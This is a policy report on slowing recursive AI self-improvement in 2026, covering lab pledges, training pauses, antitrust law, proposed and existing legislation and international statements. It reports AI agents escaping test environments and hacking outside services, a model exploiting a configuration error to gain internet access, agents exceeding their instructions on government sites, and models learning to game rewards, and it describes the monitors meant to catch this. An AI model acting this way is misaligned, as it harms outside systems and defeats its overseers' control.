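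The interviewees agreed much less about what to do. Almost all favoured more transparency, but they were divided over red lines, meaning limits that would trigger a major response from developers or governments. One said that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the risk it is meant to prevent. A benchmark score is easy to check, for example, but may have little to do with losing control. "Autonomous self-improvement" describes the danger better, but it is very hard to measure.

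A year later, 22 authors, including Hinton and senior scientists at OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, took a similar position in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). They want governments to require reports on how far labs have automated their research, and to develop ways to slow that automation, such as limits on how much capabilities can grow in a given period. They do not propose a specific limit.

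### What the public says

Campaigners' polls find strong public support for caution. In a poll that the Future of Life Institute released with its superintelligence statement, 64 percent of people thought that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe, and 5 percent supported fast, unregulated development. These figures are quoted beneath a forum post by plex (2025), *Statement on Superintelligence*.

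Another campaign, *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, offered voters two visions, and 80 percent supported the one in which humans stay in charge. But that option also promised to protect children, defend privacy and hold companies accountable, while the alternative was fast progress with few rules. A voter who cared only about children's safety would have had good reason to choose the option with those protections. Neither question was about automating AI research, so the polls provide little evidence about whether the public would accept the drawbacks of limiting it.

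### Reasons to disagree

Many researchers doubt that automated research would lead to explosive progress, and Field and colleagues heard technical reasons for scepticism in 16 of their 25 interviews. Whether it would depends mainly on how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Economists summarise this with a number, *r*, roughly how many times AI software doubles in efficiency when total research effort doubles. Once AI does all the research, more efficient software means more researchers. If *r* is above 1, each round of improvement then comes faster than the last, and if it is below 1, progress gradually slows.

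Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of *r* from 1.2 to 1.9 for three areas of AI research. If *r* stayed in that range and nothing else slowed progress, progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half of full automation. But the estimates rest on limited data, and there may well be other obstacles. If the computing power needed for useful experiments grows in proportion to the size of the largest models, an explosion driven by software alone is probably impossible, though the evidence on this is mixed.

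Even if the sceptics are right to doubt explosive growth, the method may still be unsafe. A misaligned model could pass a fault to its successor at an ordinary pace of progress too, although people would have more time to notice.

AI experts disagree about the risk of catastrophe. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, found that those least familiar with AI safety were also the least concerned. Learning about the subject may make people worry, or worried people may be more likely to study it. Lab researchers told Field and colleagues that academics had not seen how fast the technology was improving. More sceptical interviewees said that labs have a reason to exaggerate because they need to impress investors. Academics face pressure to avoid catastrophic scenarios, and one said that raising them could get a person "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

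A second group of critics distrusts the companies that issue the warnings. A limit that froze the current ranking would benefit whichever lab was ahead. Chan and colleagues warn that a badly designed limit could let a government slow every company except its favourite. In July 2026 another open letter defended open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. According to Willison (2026), Anthropic did not sign it and instead called for a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation (training a model on a rival's outputs). The company said it had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, but a smaller competitor could reasonably suspect it of self-interest.

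Self-interest does not make a warning false. Evan Greer, who directs the digital-rights group Fight for the Future, writes in *don't trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026) that the public can't trust "these self-interested billionaires" but should believe them when they call their technology dangerous. Self-protection also doesn't easily explain why people at Thinking Machines and Safe Superintelligence signed *Pacing the Frontier*, since smaller labs would have the most to lose if the current ranking of labs froze.

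Other researchers accept the danger but think a halt could do more harm than the method. One interviewee at a frontier lab predicted that AI might reach any threshold set today without much happening, and that "we may be actively harming ourselves" by banning further progress. Chan and colleagues think faster progress could bring medical cures forward by years or decades. Some interviewees also thought that enforcing red lines would take authoritarian control or unjustifiable surveillance. That objection is strong against a ban on all automated research, which would require inspectors to monitor ordinary programming, but much weaker against requiring a few large companies to report how they use AI in their research.

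### What a signature can show

Schulman wrote that he signed *Pacing the Frontier* because it "helps establish common knowledge" that labs may need to coordinate. A public list of signatories that includes the chief scientists of rival labs makes it much harder for each lab to believe that the other sees no danger, and that mistake could keep both racing. The list can also show employees who kept their worries private that hundreds of colleagues share them.

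A signature is weaker evidence that a lab would stop. Suppose a lab thinks there is a 30 percent chance that its rival would honour an agreement. Suppose 90 percent of labs that would honour an agreement sign such statements, and 60 percent of the others sign too, because they lose nothing by signing. Seeing the rival sign should raise the lab's estimate only to 39 percent, less than the 45 percent it needs in the two-lab game when the danger is 10 percent. If signing required enough sacrifice that only 20 percent of the unreliable labs did it, the estimate would rise to 66 percent.

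In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI's own builders sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", according to Global Issues' *Countries must increase AI regulation to avoid 'existential risks'* (2026). A resignation is more convincing than a signature on an open letter because it involves a real sacrifice, but it shows only what one person would give up, and the lab can carry on without them.

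Signatures also don't show that people agree on a limit. One employee may think that labs have already automated too much of their research, while another would not stop until AI does all of it. More signatures on a statement without a threshold would leave the labs in the same position as Barrett and Dannenberg's players when the threshold was very uncertain. It could help to survey lab employees anonymously about the level of automation at which they would want to stop, and whether they would stop there themselves if their counterparts at rival labs did the same.

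## What AI companies promised and what they did

An AI company that stops a training run gives its rivals time to catch up. So how companies act when their own promises become hard to keep is better evidence of how they would behave under an agreement than whether they sign it. They have been making such promises since 2023, and the time came to act on some of them in the summer of 2026.

### Promises with conditions

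Anthropic published the first responsible scaling policy in September 2023. The company borrowed the idea of graded containment from biology laboratories. It sorted models into AI Safety Levels by how much harm they could do and listed the safeguards each level required, such as protection against theft of the weights. If a model reached a new level before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic would pause training until they were.

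People can support a promise like this without agreeing on how likely the danger is. A sceptic who thinks no model will reach the threshold expects to lose nothing by signing, and a pessimist gets a commitment to stop if one does. In the two-lab game, the lab that puts the danger at 1 percent refuses to stop today, but it might agree to stop if a future test came out badly. The drawback is that such promises are easiest to make when the test is years away.

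OpenAI followed in December 2023 with its Preparedness Framework, which rated the risk from models from low to critical in areas such as cybersecurity. OpenAI promised to develop a model further only if safeguards kept its rating below critical.

In May 2024, at an AI summit in Seoul, 16 companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and the Chinese company Zhipu AI agreed to define thresholds at which a severe risk would become intolerable. Each promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risk below its thresholds. But the companies judged their own results, and a breach carried no penalty. Each also chose its own thresholds, so it could comply by setting one that its models would not reach for years.

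The promises were also mainly about what finished models could do. A lab could hand more and more of its research to AI without breaking its promises, as long as no model crossed a capability threshold. Anthropic and OpenAI later added thresholds for a model's ability to do AI research, which come closer to limiting how models are built.

The policies had some effect. In May 2025 Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 needed the third level of safeguards, so it applied them and then released the model. The safeguards took engineering work, but Anthropic did not have to give up anything it wanted to build.

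### Clauses about rivals

Anthropic's first policy had an exception for extreme emergencies, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a catastrophe was imminent. In October 2024 the company added a broader exception. If a rival passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards, because doing so would add little to the danger. It would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act.

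OpenAI adopted a similar clause in April 2025, which allowed it to relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Before doing so, OpenAI would have to confirm that the risks had really changed and publicly announce the adjustment. It would also have to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

These clauses work in the opposite way to a treaty's minimum-participation clause, which binds members once enough others have joined. One company without equivalent safeguards can release all the others from their commitments. If a lab has four rivals near the frontier and each is independently 90 percent likely to keep equivalent safeguards, there is a 34 percent chance that at least one will not.

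In February 2026 Anthropic rolled back its commitment to pause training if its models' capabilities outgrew its ability to control them, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace. It kept a narrower promise to delay dangerous work in some circumstances, such as when it had a clear lead.

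Whether Anthropic paused used to depend on its own safeguards, but under the new promise it depends largely on its rivals. One can defend the change as honest, since a promise that a company does not expect to keep misleads everyone who relies on it. But the timing was bad, because a month later Anthropic's researchers were telling the company that Mythos Preview had roughly quadrupled their output. A rival watching this would have learned that a company can drop its promise to stop shortly before the promise starts to matter.

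### Keeping reasoning readable

"Chain of Thought Monitorability: A New and Fragile Opportunity for AI Safety" (Korbak et al., July 2025), a paper by researchers at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other organisations, recommends that developers measure how well people can monitor a model through its reasoning, publish the results and take them into account when deciding how to train. This is the closest thing the industry has to a shared norm about a method of building AI, but no company promised to follow it.

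OpenAI has adopted much of this advice. It has published studies of monitorability, and in August 2026 it greatly expanded its monitoring. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company had previously monitored only what it considered its riskiest work. The new system covers all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every step and pass anything suspicious to other AI systems, which examine the model's actions and any available reasoning. Forlini's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the company had also designed its training to make models less likely to learn to lie in their reasoning.

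OpenAI and Anthropic have nevertheless graded reasoning by accident. Anthropic's errors affected several models. In May 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had made the same kind of mistake with models including GPT-5.4 Thinking and several smaller ones, according to *OpenAI Just Admitted a Safety Process Went Wrong During Training*. OpenAI found no clear signs that the affected models had become harder to monitor.

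Most of these lapses look like engineering mistakes rather than attempts to get ahead. A lab can hide the reasoning from its graders without giving up much, so competition gives it little reason to break this norm. The norm would be harder to maintain if models whose reasoning people can't read turned out to be much more capable.

### The first pauses

In June 2026 Anthropic warned that AI might soon build its own successors, but said that a pause by one lab would have limited value. Within weeks, accidents led two labs to pause anyway.

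The OpenAI agents that escaped a test environment in July hacked five services, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. In its research clusters, OpenAI immediately suspended runs that let frontier models execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It soon allowed code to run again under tighter restrictions, then reviewed the suspended work case by case.

On August 7 OpenAI determined that Astra, an unreleased model not involved in the attack, might have critical cyber capabilities. The 2025 version of its framework defined these, roughly, as the ability to find and exploit serious unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. Forlini reports that the framework committed OpenAI to pausing development at that point while it worked out further safeguards. The company paused parts of its work on Astra but said it would eventually release the model,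 according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026).

OpenAI gave more detail on August 18. It had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release while it strengthened its test environments and extended its monitoring. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold until smaller runs had produced more evidence that the models were aligned. Many other Astra runs were waiting to move to more secure systems. In its newsletter, OpenAI stressed that this was "not a pause on all research, training, or customer-facing products".

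This was the first time OpenAI had paused development over safety, and it is the clearest case of a conditional promise taking effect, though some Astra training continued where it met the new security standards. OpenAI decided for itself, however, when its safeguards were good enough. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company then announced it would rewrite the framework. About four weeks after the August 7 finding, OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, the first model it had rated critical for cybersecurity, according to Fortune (2026).

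Anthropic said in mid-August that its most capable models would not require a pause if it followed the safeguards in its risk report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). But about two weeks later it revealed that it had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks, according to Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026). The pause followed two incidents reported in late July, including one in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a British government test. The Chinese newspaper report *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (北京商报, 2026) describes a freeze on some reinforcement learning environments and a halt to non-essential training.

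Anthropic paused alone six months after dropping its promise to do so. Because it announced the pause only after it ended, no rival could respond by pausing too. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can coordinate their pace only if each sees soon enough what the other is doing.

The July employees' letter may have contributed to these pauses, as some people in the industry believed, since both companies endorsed it within hours. But OpenAI had suspended its riskiest runs immediately after the attack, and the Astra finding triggered a commitment made before the letter. One commentator widely believed to work at OpenAI called the pauses a possible success for the letter, but hoped the next one would come "before there's any absurd loss of control events".

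Both companies traced the bad behaviour partly to reinforcement learning, which can teach a model to get a high score in ways its developers did not intend. They kept using the method but added safeguards. OpenAI isolated its test environments better and applied its alignment techniques at more stages of training. Anthropic cut off most outgoing internet traffic from its computing clusters by default and built a system that blocks apparent escape attempts and alerts a person.

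### Amodei's plan

In early September, Pachocki called for an industry-wide slowdown. On the same day, OpenAI reported that its AI agents were doing 3.1 "agent-workdays" for every human workday (Constantin, 2026, *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research*). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, then told staff that the company might coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals (Siddiqui, 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*).

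On September 12, Dario Amodei published his essay on pacing the frontier. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of agents as misaligned as the ones that attacked Hugging Face could take over the entire internet.

Amodei proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier lab gives embedded evaluators continuing access to its work.
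2. Labs in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments.
3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed only to the first step, which would let outsiders check whether a lab was keeping its promises but would not slow AI down. The limits come in the second and third steps, which depend on other companies and governments.

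Amodei ranked possible international agreements by difficulty. He considered a ban on narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, the most feasible. According to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), he thought joint testing of models before release would be harder, and a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement harder still. He argued that a country would lose little strategic advantage by slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast", and that development would be much safer.

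The heads of rival labs responded to Amodei's essay the day it appeared, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). The essay came out at 10 a.m., and an hour later Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns a frontier lab, wrote "Dario is right". Altman agreed at 12:30 p.m. that "we need to pace the frontier". At 7 p.m. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct but said the details needed work.

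This did more for common knowledge than the employees' letter, because these people can order a training run to stop and each of them could see what the others had written. Musk's support was notable because he had not joined the industry's own earlier calls for a slowdown, although he had signed the 2023 letter asking labs to pause. They endorsed slowing down, but none of them had to say how much slower their own lab would go. Altman made the most concrete commitment, saying that OpenAI would also admit embedded evaluators.

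David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. He wrote that not doing so would show that they only wanted regulation that favoured them.

### The September pause

Thirteen days after the endorsements, OpenAI paused again. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that the company announced the pause hours after disclosing that its agents had exceeded their instructions on federal government websites that summer. The immediate cause of the pause was a different incident on September 20, when a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access.

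The safeguards from August partly worked. 北京商报 reports that OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm within 15 minutes and that its reviewers received the alert three minutes later. But the model had still got past the barriers meant to isolate it, even though its training already penalised such behaviour. OpenAI abandoned that training run and planned a new one with more work on alignment.

This pause was broader than the August one. It covered training, evaluation and any use of tools by the company's latest models, though ChatGPT and other public services continued as normal. OpenAI said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", and that it expected to pause again.

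To test its defences, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which the company fixed. Training resumed on October 1 without internet access, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

| Pause | What stopped | How long it lasted | Safeguards added or required |
|---|---|---|---|
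| OpenAI, July | Research runs in which frontier models could execute code or reach the internet | Varied; many Astra runs were still waiting on August 18 | Stronger isolation, checked case by case |
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks | Harder test environments and wider monitoring |
| OpenAI, August | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | No end date given on August 18 | More evidence of alignment |
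| Anthropic, summer | Some training of unreleased models | Several weeks | Automatic blocking of escape attempts, less internet access |
| OpenAI, September | Training, evaluation and tool use for its latest models | About six days | No internet access in training, repairs to newly found flaws |

In September, OpenAI's condition for resuming training was its own confidence, which no rival could check. The company announced on October 23 that training had resumed 22 days earlier. A rival that had also paused, and had waited for that announcement before restarting, would have lost 22 days of training relative to OpenAI for no benefit. Outside evaluators had found weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring earlier in the year, and Reuters reports that they had not verified the company's fixes.

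### What pausing cost

OpenAI wrote in August that meeting its new standards had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research", but it gave few figures. Experts told Fortune that the computing power used to investigate the Hugging Face attack probably cost between $4 million and $15 million, which is very little for a company reportedly preparing to sell shares at a trillion-dollar valuation.

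The pauses were also short. The two-week pause in August and the six-day pause in September add up to 20 days, or about 5.5 percent of a year. OpenAI did not stop all its research on those days. Even if it had, a lab progressing twice as fast as before would still have advanced 1.9 times as far that year as at its old pace.

The new monitoring may slow OpenAI down more than the pauses did. The company estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing power needed for the work it covers. With a fixed supply of chips, a lab could then do only about 83 percent (1/1.2) as much of that work. If all of its research needed monitoring and computing power were the only constraint, the lab would lose the equivalent of about two months every year. The real loss is smaller because much of the work is not monitored, but the loss continues after a pause ends.

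Commercial pressure can also lower the financial cost of a pause. Siddiqui reports that in September OpenAI was so short of computing power that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. A lab with such a shortage may be able to use some of the chips freed by a pause to serve paying customers.

Altman admitted in August that OpenAI had fallen behind where it wanted to be, according to ThePrint's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is slowing down*. He was describing earlier mistakes in products and pretraining, so his admission is little evidence of what the pauses cost. It does show that a company can pause, at least briefly, while it believes it is behind. In September Altman postponed OpenAI's share sale beyond 2026, saying the company had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company. The delay could cost OpenAI far more than the pauses, though companies delay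 share sales for many reasons.

### Racing while calling for restraint

In November 2026 the Future of Life Institute publicised a statement accusing Anthropic of a "reckless bid for technological dominance". Its signatories included the psychologist Steven Pinker and co-founders of xAI and Hugging Face. Max Tegmark, the institute's chair, said Anthropic's executives warned the public about recursive self-improvement while telling potential investors that it was their competitive advantage.

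Some of the institute's evidence is weak. It cites a 2023 pitch to investors for a "next-gen algorithm for AI self-teaching", but that phrase could describe training a model on feedback from another model, which Anthropic was already doing openly. The filing for Anthropic's share sale is much stronger evidence, because a company can face legal penalties for misleading investors. In the filing, Anthropic disclosed that Claude was writing more than 90 percent of the company's code, up from more than 80 percent in May, and that the company "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI.

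The labs reply that they can't stop alone. Amodei argues that democratic countries can slow down only by as much as their lead over China, since projects there would otherwise pull ahead. Anthropic says it wants the industry to have a lawful, verifiable way to pace itself as soon as possible. Altman differed somewhat in August, when he wrote that the whole field would have to coordinate but that OpenAI would "act unilaterally in the meantime", according to ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026). In September he said OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before working on safety.

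Whether a lab can usefully stop alone depends on where the danger comes from. When OpenAI's agents attack another company, OpenAI faces the blame, and it can remove that danger by pausing its own training. In the version of the two-lab game where each lab runs a separate risk, a lab does best to stop once the risk is high enough, whatever its rival does. The summer's pauses fit this pattern, since labs stopped alone, for days or weeks, when their own systems had misbehaved or might soon do so.

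Recursive self-improvement is partly the same kind of danger, because a lab could lose control of a successor it built. But a lab that stopped automating its research would still be exposed to whatever its rivals built, and it would fall further behind each month. The labs' reply is therefore much more convincing as an objection to a long halt to automated research than to a short pause to repair security. None of the pauses targeted automated research, although they must have interrupted some of it.

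The reply does not justify everything the labs did, because a company can say in advance what would make it pause, and announce promptly when it starts and stops, whatever its rivals do. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a nonprofit on AI standards, told Nolan that the pauses were a good first step but that the field needs "predictable, verifiable pacing", not ad hoc decisions. Admitting evaluators is a step in that direction because it makes it harder for a company to return to racing in secret.

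Acting on Anthropic's threshold for accelerated research will be harder than responding to the accidents of 2026 was. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI had angry outsiders to answer to and a security problem to fix. A lab that crosses such a threshold because its AI researchers are working unusually well will have neither, and stopping will mean giving up what it has described to investors as an advantage.

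## What governments can do and have done

A government can stop a lab that carries on after crossing its own threshold, which rival labs cannot do. It can also allow rivals to make agreements that competition law might otherwise forbid, and negotiate with other states whose labs its laws don't cover.

### Permission to coordinate

Competition law stops rivals from agreeing to compete less, which includes agreeing to slow down AI. In the United States, the Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union gives agreements that limit "technical development" as an example of what it forbids. These rules apply to agreements between companies, so a company can still pause on its own.

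Governments have taken action against companies for jointly holding back technology. In 1969 US carmakers settled a federal lawsuit that accused them of conspiring to delay pollution controls. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required.

US courts have rejected a defence similar to the one AI labs would offer, which is that their agreement protects the public. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers argued that competing on price would lead to cheap and dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court held that a group cannot defend a restraint on competition by arguing that competition itself is harmful, which is close to what labs mean when they call their race dangerous.

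A narrow safety rule, such as hiding the chain of thought from graders, would be easier to defend than a common cap on how fast capabilities grow. Labs that agreed to the rule could still compete to build the best model, whereas the cap would directly restrict that competition.

Conditional pledges carry some legal risk too. In 2006 the US Federal Trade Commission settled a case against Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupons. The company's chief executive had used a call with investors to signal to a rival how their price war could end. The commission treated this as an invitation to collude, although the rival had not accepted it. A lab that publicly offered to slow down if its rivals did might face the same accusation.

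Existing exemptions and guidance help only in part:

- The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives joint research projects more lenient treatment, but it generally does not protect agreements that restrict the members' other research.
- The Justice Department can tell companies in advance whether it would challenge a plan. Its answer does not stop customers or competitors from suing, and they can recover three times their losses.
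- In 2014 US competition authorities stated that properly designed sharing of information about cyber threats was unlikely to break the law. Labs could cite this when sharing reports of incidents, but it has no bearing on limits.
- Section 708 of the Defense Production Act gives companies a defence when they follow a voluntary agreement that the government has sponsored for national defence. Federal officials used it in 2020 to coordinate medical supplies.
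- EU law exempts agreements whose benefits reach consumers, but not if they eliminate competition. An agreement that every frontier lab had to join might fail that test.

Section 708 comes closest to what the labs need, but it works only if the administration wants an agreement. Congress could also write an antitrust exemption or impose a limit itself. Companies would not be conspiring by obeying that limit, and rivals can legally lobby together for such a law.

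Anthropic wants a lawful way for the industry to pace itself, while Altman has said that OpenAI need not wait for an antitrust exemption. He was right about embedded evaluators and pauses that each lab takes alone, but a joint limit may need an exemption. Geo News' *Is it possible to slow down the development of AI?* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did not immediately respond when AFP asked whether they were discussing coordination.

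### Powers to stop a lab

The main AI safety bill before Congress is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in the House of Representatives in July with colleagues from both parties. It was still in committee in September, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act*.

The bill would let the secretary of commerce suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". This means a present or impending risk that the model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. Only certain kinds of incident count, such as a biological attack, a cyberattack that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight, or the model's escape from its developer's control.

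The secretary could issue a provisional order based on a preliminary judgement. It would take effect as soon as the lab received it and could last up to 45 days, more than twice as long as OpenAI's August and September pauses combined. A final order would require written findings and last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it with new findings. A lab could ask the Commerce Department for a hearing within ten days, but except for constitutional claims, it could not go to court until the secretary issued a final order. The penalty for a violation would be up to $10 million a day, and people who wilfully broke an order could face ten years in prison.

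Some of the evidence would come from outside assessors, licensed by the government, whom the largest developers would have to hire. The assessors would report at least every six months on risks, including those from models used only inside the lab. If they found an imminent catastrophic risk, they would have 72 hours to refer it to the secretary.

An order has to name a model, but it could still be used to stop a method of building AI. The secretary could restrict the model's use "for particular purposes", which could include AI research, and let the lab keep using it for everything else. Unless the secretary decided otherwise, the order would also cover later models trained in substantial part on the named model's outputs, but it might not cover a model whose training code the named model wrote. The secretary would have to state the criteria for lifting each order and lift it once the lab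 met them.

The imminence requirement is a bigger obstacle. A model breaking into other companies' systems could meet it, but a lab whose automated research has doubled in speed might not, because nobody could point to an impending incident even if a fault was slowly building up through successive models.

The bill also applies only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Officials could raise that threshold but not lower it. If training became three times as efficient each year, a lab that needs 8 × 10^26 operations for a model today could build an equally capable one below the threshold in two years. Computing power that AI agents use to do research would not count towards the total.

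*The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* argues that the Act does little to set up the office that would carry it out. This is a practical problem because an emergency power is of little use without staff who can judge when to use it.

### Anthropic's draft and the EU's law

In October 2026 Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the bill uses the same figures of 50 people and $1 billion, but the Commerce Department would have to persuade a judge before it could block a model's release or use.

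Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, reports that the judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or to outside evaluators. The judge would also have to consider how blocking the model would harm its developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft does not tell the judge to consider the harm from not blocking it. Evaluators would register with the department but would not need a licence or have to meet federal standards. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI expects them to compete to offer the cheapest, least bothersome audits.

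Anthropic has some reason to want a judge involved. The Department of Defense had designated it a supply chain risk, and in March 2026 a federal judge granted the company a preliminary injunction, according to LawAI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*. Under the FRONTIER Act, an official with a grudge could stop a lab for weeks before an ordinary court challenge could begin. But a judge weighing a disputed technical case from scratch may take longer than an emergency allows. A short emergency order with court review within days would address both problems better than either bill.

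Hashim also credits Anthropic's draft for addressing the risks of automated AI research, which the FRONTIER Act does not do. But the draft would stop states from suspending models over catastrophic risk and would not let the Commerce Department set safety standards, so only Congress could strengthen the rules. After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and the company would revise it.

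Under Article 93 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can already require a developer to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. The Commission can run its own tests of the model and draw on warnings from a panel of independent scientists. A developer that refuses faces a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

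The AI Act mainly regulates products and generally exempts research and development on a model before the developer puts it on the market. But developers that sell the most capable models in Europe have to assess and reduce risks that arise from developing them, which gives the Commission some influence over their methods. The Act probably doesn't cover a model that a lab in California uses only for its own research.

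If a developer offers to take measures against a systemic risk, the AI Act lets the European Commission make that offer legally binding. A lab could therefore turn a conditional promise to limit a method into an obligation, at least for models it sells in Europe.

| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Bill in committee | Draft, under revision | Law |
| Who decides | Secretary of commerce, with later court review | Federal judge | European Commission, with court review |
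| Evidence needed | Finding of imminent catastrophic risk | Proof of imminent catastrophic risk in court | Evaluation that raises serious, substantiated concern |
| Models used only inside a lab | Covered explicitly | Covered if "use" includes the lab's own | Mostly exempt |

### Limits on automated research

These laws are designed to deal with a dangerous model. In *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues at the AI Futures Project tentatively propose rules that would limit how labs build models, whether or not there is an emergency.

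The simplest rule would temporarily require labs to use all their computing power to serve customers, leaving none for improving models. A looser version would reserve 70 percent for customers and 25 percent for safety research, leaving 5 percent for everything else. Labs would have to publish nearly all the code and results from the safety share. A lab that used this share to make its models more capable would therefore be giving its discoveries to its rivals, so auditors would not have to judge whether a project was really about safety.

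Another rule, aimed directly at recursive self-improvement, would let labs use a model for AI research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier. The delay would slow the cycle in which each model helps build the next, and would give people time to find faults in a model before it worked on its successor. The rule would also be much easier to define than a ban on "too much automation", though it would not limit how much research a lab handed to older models.

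Lifland and colleagues would eventually prefer a limit on risk, with independent assessors estimating the risk. Their example is a limit of 1 percent existential risk per month. A lab that stayed at that limit for a year would run about an 11 percent risk of catastrophe, so the limit would need to be far lower. They concede that such estimates are subjective and that an incompetent or malicious government could misuse them.

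### What governments have said together

On September 21, 2026, leaders including those of Germany, Canada, Australia and South Africa published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). The Finnish president's website listed 22 signatories, including three foreign ministers, from 20 countries and the European Commission. A day later, Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries. Neither the United States nor China had signed.

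The leaders called for mandatory testing before release, independent evaluation and shared reporting of serious incidents. They also wanted UN members to "explore creating" an institution that could set standards, help with verification and bring states together when AI crosses capability thresholds. They did not ask anyone to slow down, and their statement does not mention automated research. Testing before release would catch some dangerous models, but it would come too late to stop developers from using a dangerous method to build them.

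The signatories govern few of the companies that build frontier models, but some signatories have influence over the supply of chips. The Netherlands is home to ASML, the only company that sells the machines needed to make the most advanced chips. They didn't threaten this in their statement, but if these countries made access to the machines conditional on safety rules, they would have something like the trade threat in the Montreal Protocol.

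On September 7, UN human rights chief Volker Türk told the Human Rights Council that he shared industry insiders' concern about an existential risk from AI, according to Reuters' *AI could pose 'existential' risk to humanity, UN rights chief warns* (2026). The Next Web's *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (2026) reports that he asked the countries that host AI development or belong to its supply chains to agree on red lines. A week later, according to Brakel, Türk urged countries to press companies to limit recursive self-improvement immediately, until researchers had worked out how to make it safe. This is a clear call to restrain a method of building AI, but Türk has no power to enforce it.

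Later meetings returned to testing and general principles. In Paris on November 9, governments and AI companies promised to check the strongest models for dangerous abilities and to alert each other to serious incidents, according to *Finland's AI Safety Push* (Teige, 2026). The main message of a UN summit in Barbados two weeks later was that AI development should be human-centred and well governed, according to Finland's transport ministry (Telecompaper, *UN Special Summit on AI Safety stresses need for human-centric and well-governed*).

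### The United States and China

The United States and China, which have the most advanced AI industries, have agreed on much less. After a summit in September 2026, the US government announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for discussing AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). These could help the two governments understand an accident, but neither requires a lab to change what it does.

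President Trump and President Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails", but he did not describe any. In its account, China called for AI to remain "always under human control", as Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) found no such agreement in any written statement from the talks.

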